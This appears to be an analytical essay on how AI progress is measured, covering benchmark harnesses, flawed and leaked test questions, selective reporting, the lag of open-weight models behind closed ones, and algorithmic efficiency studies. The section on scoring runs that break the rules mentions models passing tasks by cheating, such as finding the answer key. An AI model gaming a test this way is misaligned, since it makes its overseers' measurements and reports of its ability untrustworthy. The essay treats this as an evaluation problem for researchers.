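The best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 percentage points and cuts the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000. Astra scores much higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

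OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. Many news reports compared it with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did the same. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so a fair comparison shows an eightfold rise instead of a thirteenfold one. OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered, since in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about Sol and the same two features.

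The Standard harness score is better for comparing developers, while the Provider Adapter score is probably closer to what customers get if their software uses OpenAI's features. A hospital whose supplier wrote its own software around the model may get neither result. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which seems the best solution. A trend line should use only one of them, because switching partway would add a jump unrelated to the model.

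Similar differences appear in simpler tests. Google reported that one of its Gemini models scored 71.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with five worked examples in the prompt. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report that outside researchers got 65.2% with the same number of examples. They also ran about a hundred everyday tasks of their own daily in the second half of August 2026. The three best models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often changed rank from one day to the next.

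Ho and colleagues partly avoid this problem by excluding agent software tuned for one benchmark. But when a model has several results under different settings, they take the highest. This again produces the best-of-*k* effect, which favours models that many people have tested, mostly the famous ones.

### Scoring runs that break the rules

A model sometimes gets a passing score by cheating, for example by finding the answer key. The tester can count such a run as a failure, leave it out or let the pass stand.

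Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take skilled people four hours. It passes 50 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if the tester counts the cheating attempts as failures, 62.5% if the tester excludes them, and 70% if the tester counts them as passes. With METR's formula and a *β* of 1, these rates correspond to time horizons of 4 hours, 6 hours 40 minutes and 9 hours 20 minutes.

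Counting cheating as a pass makes the score too high, but counting it as a failure may make the score too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. If newer models cheat more often, this choice will also affect the trend.

### Flawed and leaked questions

In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop using SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so even correct solutions to all 500 might score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores.

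Flaws of this kind are common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, broken software and faulty marking. It flagged 25.7% of them as having a major flaw. The share was 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding, but about 42% in both medicine and safety. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models.

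The overall figure is only a rough guide, because an AI auditor also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared its findings on another coding benchmark with 21 faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix. A version of the auditor that could also read recordings of models' attempts found 14 of them. The fixes matched 58% of its findings, and some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

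Tasks that reject correct answers lower scores and flatten the trend. If 16% of tasks are impossible to pass and a model's success rate on the others rises from 40% to 80%, its score rises only from 34% to 67%. The best models reach the 84% ceiling first, and weaker models then appear to catch up because the test no longer measures improvements in the best models.

Leaked questions can raise benchmark scores without any gain in ability. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly filled in 57% of the MMLU answers that researchers had hidden from it, far more than chance would explain. Questions spread across the web after publication, so later models are more likely to have trained on them. Small developers train on the web too, so leaks do not necessarily favour the leaders.

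### Replacing solved benchmarks

Benchmark makers also try to write tests that current models mostly fail, and they replace each test when models have nearly solved it. The published curve for each test therefore covers the period when scores were rising fastest.

The table below uses the formula behind the ECI to show how steep this can look. It follows the best model and one that stays 10 ECI points behind it on a benchmark with an *α* of 0.21. The best model starts at 5%, and both improve by 14 ECI points a year.

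| Time since launch | Best model | Model 10 points behind | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5% | 1% | 4 |
| 1 year | 50% | 11% | 39 |
| 2 years | 95% | 70% | 25 |
| 3 years | nearly 100% | 98% | 2 |

On this benchmark alone, the leader first appears to pull ahead and the other model then appears to catch up, although their relative ability has not changed. If everyone stops reporting the test after two years, the chart ends before the weaker model has caught up.

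ARC-AGI-3 went through this cycle in about six months. When it launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, and by September Astra had scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. ARC Prize is already considering what its next benchmark should measure. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI also listed 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, so developers will soon need other tests to show improvement in new models.

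Some benchmark makers select questions that particular models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, kept only those that five chosen models all failed. Wohnig and colleagues object that this penalises those five and favours any new model. Suppose six models are equally good, and each has an independent 20% chance of answering any question correctly. If five of them are used to select the questions, those five score zero and the sixth scores 20%. The real effect should be smaller, because models tend to fail the same questions, but part of the first rise in scores on such a test comes from how the questions were selected rather than from better models.

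An index that adjusts for difficulty removes most of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. The first models to do well on them would then get slightly too much credit until more results came in.

### When a bias changes the growth rate

A published score is the true score plus any bias from selection, so the growth in published scores is the true growth plus any change in that bias. In this example, true capability rises by 14 points a year.

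| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 150 | 164 | 178 | 14 |
| With a constant bias of 3 points | 153 | 167 | 181 | 14 |
| With a bias that starts at 0 and grows by 3 points a year | 150 | 167 | 184 | 17 |

The bias from private testing is unlikely to grow for long. With a *σ* of 11, testing 27 variants instead of one adds 22 Arena points, but doubling to 54 adds only about 3 more. Better harnesses could raise scores for many years, but that gain is only partly a bias because customers who can use the harnesses will share in it.

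The same reasoning applies to the gap between leaders and others. If selection adds 5 points to the leaders' scores and 1 point to everyone else's, the gap looks 4 points too wide, but both groups' growth rates are still correct. The growth rates would be wrong only if one of those amounts changed over time.

### Do models score higher on the benchmarks that developers report?

Ho and colleagues tested for selective reporting and found no statistically significant sign of it. They reasoned that if developers tune their models for the tests they report, or report only good results, models should seem more capable on those tests than on others.

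The researchers counted a benchmark as reported if OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral had ever published a result on it. The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had results for the most models.

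They then estimated every model's capability separately from each set. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both sets, repeated the analysis with each benchmark in that role and averaged the results. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported set, or nearly 3 ECI points. At the long-run growth rate of 0.55 units a year, that is less than three months of progress.

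To test whether chance could explain the gap, they randomly split the benchmarks into two equal sets and measured the difference, repeating this 100 times for each common benchmark. Random splits often produced a gap as large as the real one. The *p*-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Another of their checks suggests that the trend doesn't depend on a few favorable benchmarks. They recalculated the growth rate 100 times, each time leaving out a random group of benchmarks. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

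This is good evidence against a very large effect, but the test could easily miss a moderate one. It used only 19 benchmarks, and a rough calculation from the average *p*-value suggests that the gap would have to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant. The observed gap is in the direction that critics would expect.

The two sets are also not fully distinct, because a benchmark counts as "reported" once one developer publishes a result on it, even if the other seven never trained for it. Developers may also train on tasks that resemble an unreported test, which would raise scores on both sets and leave no gap. Because the comparison averages over all models, it can't show whether leading developers gain more from selection than others.

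The test's biggest limitation for studying trends is that it measures one average gap and doesn't show whether that gap is growing. If all 0.12 units had built up over two years, the bias would have added 0.06 units a year, about a tenth of the measured growth rate. WeirdML, one of the unreported benchmarks, is a small reason to look into this, because its second version showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis. One benchmark with a short history is weak evidence, but a natural next step would be to compare growth on reported and unreported tests.

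### Models that outsiders cannot test

All the published trends leave out models that exist only inside a company. A developer may finish a model months before releasing it, or may never release it. The best published score is then lower than the best score anyone has achieved, which works against the upward biases.

At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month delay between finishing a model and releasing it leaves published scores about 3.5 points behind. That is slightly more than the gap Ho and colleagues found between reported and unreported benchmarks, so the two biases could roughly cancel. If the delay grew from one month to six over a year, models released at the end of that year would be only seven months more advanced than those released at the start, and published growth would fall to about 8 points. If the delay shrank, progress would look faster than it was.

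We have little public evidence about how large the hidden lead is. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up included unreleased models, and it was slightly higher than Anthropic's earlier figure, which left out the newest of those models. This suggests that leaving out internal models can hide part of a change in pace, though outsiders can't check the scores.

A model doesn't affect the typical user until its release. Before then, it still matters for the gap between leading developers and everyone else, because staff at those developers may already be using systems better than any on the charts.

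## How far behind the best are other models?

A gap of eight ECI points means very little to a hospital or a ministry, so analysts usually convert score gaps into the number of months one group of models is behind another. There are two ways to do this, and they can give quite different results for the same models.

### Turning points into months

Dividing a model's gap in points by the frontier's yearly gain gives a quick estimate of how far behind it is in time. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private), with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. At 14 points a year, that gap is about seven months.

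The other way is to look up when the frontier was last at the same score. If *F(t)* is the best closed score at time *t* and *G(t)* is the best score in the other group, the lag *L* solves

$$F(t-L)=G(t)$$

On a graph, the gap is the vertical distance between the two curves and the lag is the horizontal distance. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day of the same period and got an average of four months, not seven.

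Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats near-ties. It re-estimated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is lenient because an open model that is very probably worse can still count as having caught up, and noisier scores shorten the measured lag. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Six months is the better estimate of how long open models took to become as good as closed ones, rather than how long it took until tests could no longer clearly separate them.

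The frontier also rises in steps, which can make the two methods' results differ in either direction. The table below applies both methods to five models on the day each came out, using Epoch AI's published scores and the strict rule.

| Model | Released | ECI | Best score that day | Gap ÷ 14 points a year | Time since a better model first appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 142.8 | 8.3 months | 3.5 months |
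| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 153.5 | 6.0 months | 7.5 months |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | April 2026 | 149.9 | 157.7 | 6.7 months | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.6 | 157.7 | 5.3 months | 5.0 months |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 155.1 | 157.7 | 2.2 months | 2.0 months |

DeepSeek-V3 came out nine days after OpenAI's o1 raised the record by about six points. That jump immediately widened the vertical gap but did not affect the horizontal one. A tiny difference in scores can change the horizontal lag by months. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 and GPT-5 scored 150.00, a difference far too small to measure, yet it means GLM-5.1's lag is counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025. If we treat GLM-5.1 as level with GPT-5 and with GPT-5 Pro, which is only 0.3 points higher, the next better model is Gemini 3 Pro from November, and the lag falls by more than three months,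 to 4.6 months.

Dividing a model's score gap by the frontier's yearly gain also misstates how far behind the model is when the frontier's pace has changed. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Suppose a hypothetical model from October 2024 scored 10 points below the frontier. The frontier had gained 7.5 of those points in the six months since April, and the other 2.5 had taken nearly four months at the old pace, so the model was almost ten months behind. Dividing the gap by the newer rate gives eight months, and using the older rate gives fifteen.

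### Open-weight models since 2023

Epoch AI estimated that from January 2023 to October 2025 the best open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) and 7 points (0 to 14). The gap varied widely, and at times there was none. DeepSeek-V2 was the first open model to catch up with GPT-4, after about 14 months, and it did so only under the lenient rule, scoring 125 against GPT-4's 126. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from its release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

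The rise from 3.5 months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Four months is well inside the earlier interval, and the two figures measure slightly different things. The October 2025 method measured the gap between the curves only at scores that open models had already reached, so it left out any wait still in progress. If a closed model had set a new level a year earlier and no open model had matched it yet, that year would not have counted. The 2026 method measures the gap day by day, so it includes these waits.

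### Five lags for one model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups soon compared it with closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science, software and cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cybersecurity, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives separate results for short and long tasks. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's combined index.

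| Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

The model and its release date are the same in every row, so the choice of test alone can nearly double the lag.

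AISI's two results suggest that a model can be close behind the best on short tasks but further behind on long, hard ones. On the short tasks, each model had five attempts at problems such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. The longer tests included a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, ending up about where Opus 4.5 did. DeepSeek's V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the cyber frontier.

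AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its estimates of the lag may be slightly too long. Still, seven months is a better estimate than four for long autonomous attacks.

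Other cyber estimates are close to the longer figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result that puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on an index of only cyber tests. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months from 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also found that the cyber time horizon of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models with that lag can handle tasks about half as long as the best models can. Outside cyber, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

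It is hard to say whether the cyber lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, but the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. A lag measured against older models can't show how long open models will take to match those two.

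### Do public benchmarks make the gap look smaller?

Epoch AI warns that its four-month figure may understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public tests. CAISI's results include a private software test, PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another language.

| Benchmark | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
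|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| PortBench (software) | no | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

All four models score near the ceiling on the first two tests, so neither way of measuring a lag works there. The vertical gap is tiny whatever the real difference in ability, and the frontier's curve is almost flat, so a one-point error can move the horizontal lag by many months. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, which is a larger difference than any between the four models.

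PortBench shows a 38-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. The test being private may not be the main reason, because the gap is also 36 points on ExploitBench, which is public. Both tests are hard enough to leave room for a gap.

Comparing how often models fail on the two software tests is a fairer check on tuning. GLM-5.2 fails 2.4 times as often as Mythos Preview on the public test and 2.9 times as often on the private one. The ratio rises from 1.3 to 2.7 against GPT-5.5 but falls from 1.9 to 1.5 against Opus 4.8. This is modest evidence of tuning, and it comes from one model and one private test.

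The evidence against relying on developers' own claims is stronger. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it at most two months behind. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is more than four months older.

### Other developers and smaller models

Closed models can also trail the frontier. Meta's closed Muse Spark was two months behind at release, although Meta is one of the five developers with the most computing power. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, available as a preview in April 2026, scored 150.2, which was 7.6 points below the best model and slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6. Lags are short at the very top, where GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by less than two months in September 2026.

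Some developers have fallen much further behind. Over two years, Mistral's best score rose by 18 points less than OpenAI's, a difference equal to more than a year of frontier progress.

The main estimate for models that run on a home computer comes from Epoch AI. In August 2025, it found that the best models that fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The range partly reflects differences between tests, but the lag is also ambiguous within a single test. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. That nearly matched the 75% OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier, but the last record set by a closed model that EXAONE beat was o1-mini's 62%, from ten months earlier. Epoch AI adds that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models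 are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

ECI scores allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest model in the 2025 analysis, and scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level ten months earlier. That lag is still within Epoch AI's range, but the score is for the version Alibaba hosts, which may differ from the one people can download.

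### The best of a group and its middle

Almost all of these lags compare the best closed model with the best member of another group. The four-month lag for open-weight models, for example, describes only the best open-weight model at a given time, and the rest are further behind. Mistral Small 3.2 came out less than a month before EXAONE 4.0 and runs on the same graphics card, but it scored only 51% on GPQA Diamond, a level frontier models had passed a year earlier.

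The median tested model released between January and mid-August 2026 was about nine months behind the best one, assuming progress of 14 ECI points a year. The median model from outside the five leading developers was nearly twelve months behind. Some of this gap comes from comparing models released in January with a record set in June, so the lag on release day was shorter, but someone choosing among those models in August would have faced the whole gap.

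Rankings of models can also make developers look closer together than they are. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, the tenth-best model was about 4 points, or less than four months, behind the best. But OpenAI made five of the top ten models and Google, Anthropic and Meta made the rest, and the tenth-best developer is much further down the ranking.

I know of no published estimate of the median developer's lag, but the same data allow a rough one. Thirteen developers had a scored model from 2026 by August, so the median is the seventh. In the May data, the seventh-best developer's top model scored about 150, roughly eight months behind GPT-5.5 Pro. All thirteen could afford to train a model that Epoch AI thought worth scoring. There doesn't seem to be a usable estimate for the many developers below that level, or for the thousands of small open-weight models that people adapt from larger ones.

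### Does a steady lag mean an equal rate?

If open models stay the same number of months behind the frontier, they should improve at the same rate. Epoch AI's scores allow a direct check. Each row below shows yearly gains from a different starting date to 20 April 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6.

| Start | Best open score | Best closed score | Open gain per year | Closed gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
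| July 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 129.7 | 130.0 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| December 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) | 133.1 | 142.8 | 14.1 | 11.3 |
| May 2025 (updated DeepSeek-R1) | 142.2 | 147.3 | 10.5 | 11.7 |

Open models fell behind when measured from July 2024, when the two groups were level, but gained ground when measured from December 2024, just after o1's release. From May 2025, the two groups improved at nearly the same rate. The end date slightly favours open models, because GPT-5.5 Pro raised the closed record by 1.6 points three days later. The best open models have improved at about the frontier's pace, but one or two years is too short to detect a difference of two or three points a year.

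The equality also fails temporarily whenever the frontier changes speed. Suppose a group is always twelve months behind. In the year after April 2024, the frontier gains 15 points, while the group gains only the 8 points that the frontier gained the year before. The gap grows from 8 points to 15 although the lag hasn't changed. A forecaster who sees only the scores could conclude that the group will keep improving about half as fast as the frontier, but it would speed up a year after the frontier did. With a lag of six months, the mismatch would last six months.

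A single developer can fall behind even when the lag for the group is steady. The best open-weight model came from Meta in July 2024, DeepSeek in May 2025, Moonshot in April 2026 and Z.ai in June 2026. Meta's next leading model, Muse Spark, was not open. An organisation that chose one of these developers in 2024 and stayed with its open models could have fallen much further behind than the average lag suggests.

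## Why do models below the frontier improve, and do they catch up?

The best open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, even though most of their developers have much less compute. These developers keep up partly by enlarging their own training runs, but they also adopt better training methods, some published and some private, and can train on text that stronger models have written. A forecaster needs to know how much each of these contributes, because only some would continue if the leading developers slowed down.

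### A study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a regression to separate these causes. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight, with each model's training compute and its score on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Their equation is

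$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}(c)+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the score after a correction for guessing and *c* is training compute. The data are split into three periods, and *δ_t* is the same for all models from the same period, so it captures methods that spread across the field. The term *ν_j* is the same for all models from one developer and captures private know-how, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term *ε* covers whatever is specific to a single model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which accounts for points being harder to gain near 0% and 100%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left side, which would raise a score of 30% to about 49%.

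Any of these effects converts into an equivalent amount of compute:

$$M=10^{\,\delta_t/\beta_c}$$

For the last period, *δ_t* is 0.692, which gives an *M* of 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a score from late 2024 or early 2025. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year. All the measured progress came by the middle period, when the effect was already 0.702. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, the same calculation gives only 2.2x, and the data are also consistent with no shared progress.

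Developers differ a lot in how much they get from their compute. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from each operation as small developers do, and Microsoft gets 60.5 times as much. Models from the same developer also differ. After removing period and developer effects, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency does as well as a model at the 10th percentile with 41 times the compute. Some of that spread must come from errors in the compute data and from models that developers tuned for other work.

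Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explains 14%. Nearly half of the variation is specific to the individual model, so compute alone is a poor predictor of a typical model's score.

The study attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The table breaks down the change in log-odds for the best model and for the cheapest major-developer model that scores at least 15%.

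| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Cheapest above 15%: Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute rose about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, which alone would predict a larger gain than the one observed. GPT-4.5 scored lower than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. In the other column, compute fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly, with shared and private methods contributing about equally to offset the lost compute. Including small developers makes the fall in compute nearly 8,000-fold, but the paper doesn't show the details.

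### How reliable is the frontier result?

The compute figures behind the 80% to 90% estimate are uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 19 times the value in Epoch AI's September 2025 table. With Epoch AI's value and the same regression slope, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 1.9, which is still three-quarters of the gain.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depend on this outside source. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the last record-holder, and compute contributes 1.5 out of a gain of 1.8. (The paper prints a total of 2.5, which doesn't match the two scores.) The 1.5 depends on how the study calculates compute, which is six times a model's parameters times its training tokens, the word fragments it learns from. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion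 parameters for each token, but the study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches the full 671 billion. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and compute then explains only about a quarter of the gain.

Correcting the data would also change the regression slope, so these checks are rough. Compute was probably the main reason GPT-4.5 scored so far above Llama 2, but the data don't support a share as precise as 80% to 90%. The same error would make DeepSeek's own methods look much less efficient than they are.

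The study is also limited by its data, which end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. Adding ten reasoning models made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute. The study also relies mainly on one benchmark. On a mathematics test, the estimate of shared progress was 11x instead of 7.5x, and the spread between individual models was 186-fold. Most of the 809 models are adaptations of about 200 base models, so there are far fewer independent training runs than models.

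### Reaching an old level and reaching a new one

Catch-up efficiency is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best model, and only part of it comes from better methods. Measuring that part in compute would require using the old methods to train a model to the new level, which nobody does because it would cost far too much.

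Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They warned that this figure could greatly understate progress, because the old methods would have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach some newer capabilities.

Catching up can also be easier than leading. A follower knows the level is reachable, can read what the leader has published, and can often train on the leader's outputs. Estimates of the yearly saving therefore depend on whether they include these advantages.

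| Method | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x (often rounded to 3x) | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Record-setting models by capability score | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Cheapest model in each narrow band of scores | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x |
| Cheapest model above each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16x (median) or nearly 60x (weighted average) | 2x to about 30,000x |

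The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stages that make the model a useful assistant. The range of 2x to 6x a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appears to be the same study's uncertainty interval, so it shouldn't count as separate support.

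To get the 6x figure, Ho and colleagues first measured how much capability rises with compute within a family of models that share one training recipe, such as the different sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They then attributed any further improvement over time to better methods. The estimate depends heavily on the family used, with Llama 2 giving 4x a year and Llama 3.1 giving 20x. At the central estimate, a developer whose compute never grew would gain about 7 ECI points a year, just over half of the frontier's long-run rate of 13.

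That gives methods a bigger role than the 809-model study does. Part of the difference is probably that Ho and colleagues include reasoning models. By one estimate, the move to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

*The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by as much as 60x a year. The analysis behind that figure tracks the least compute any model used to reach the score. This is the most direct way to measure catch-up, but an inefficient first model can distort the result badly. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, scored about the same and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues point out that someone carelessly extrapolating from this pair would get a fivefold saving every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

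Critics of the 60x figure made a similar objection about Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which they thought had used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. Removing both models lowers the average from 57x to 44x and leaves the median at 16x, so they don't explain most of the estimate. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models get part of their score from compute that the training figure doesn't include. Closed models without compute estimates are also missing from the data, and some of them might have reached a given capability level with little compute.

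An estimate of 3x a year is probably too low for catching up with a recent model, because followers also benefit from better post-training and from other models' outputs. The median of 16x is more believable than the average of 60x, but the evidence is too weak to narrow the rate beyond a range of about 5x to 20x.

### Do small developers gain as much from better methods?

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that this is wrong. They started from an earlier finding that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to reproduce the gain piece by piece.

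Researchers trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. The improvements they tested in combination reduced it by 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x expected from multiplying their separate gains.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending these curves to the compute of a 2023 model gives the Transformer an advantage of 352x. Developers also learned to divide compute better between a larger model and more training text, which adds 3.7x at that scale. With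 the other improvements, the total gain is about 3,360x. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total might be 20x, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long, and a small error in either curve would change the result a great deal. Two statistical studies also found little sign of the effect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that changes in how performance scales with compute contributed almost nothing. Mertens and colleagues found that the benefit of extra compute rose from 0.64 to 0.80 log-odds per tenfold increase between their first and last periods, but the rise could be due to chance. Their data also begin five years after the Transformer appeared, so they couldn't have detected its effect.

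*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme model to show what scale dependence could mean:

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

*C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the available methods, and *T* is training compute. Suppose *A* rises from 2 to 10. The capability of a developer with a *T* of 10 rises from 20 to 100, while that of a developer with a *T* of 1 stays at 1. In practice, small developers gain something, and a company that trains with 10^24 FLOP is large enough to benefit from the Transformer's advantage. A university group with a few graphics cards benefits less.

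The same work suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large runs because compute was growing. If so, they could turn to methods that help small runs once compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues take the more pessimistic view that limits on compute would also substantially slow progress in methods.

### Training on another model's output

Distillation means training a model, usually a small one, to imitate a larger model's outputs. It can make catching up seem to require less compute than it does, because the usual compute figure covers only the small model's own training.

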